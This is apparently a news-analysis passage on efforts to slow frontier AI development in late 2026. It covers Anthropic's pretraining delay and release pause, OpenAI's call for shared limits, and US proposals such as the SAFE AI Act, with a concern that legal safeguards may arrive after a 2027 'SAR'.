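On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody else saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the delay wasn't a response to METR's November report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the 14-day wait could grow over time.

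The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. One company's restraint does little to slow the industry if its rivals carry on.

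The US government has asked for more scrutiny but hasn't ordered a slowdown. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

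AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain. Democrats will control Congress from January, and in a September poll 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. A new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

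The draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, comes closest to a legal slowdown. It would let CAISI, the federal body that tests AI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027. The commerce secretary would be able almost at once to issue emergency orders to halt development. If a SAR did arrive in 2027, the United States would therefore depend on the secretary recognising the danger and being willing to use that power, because the full system of tests and limits would be ready only for a later SAR.
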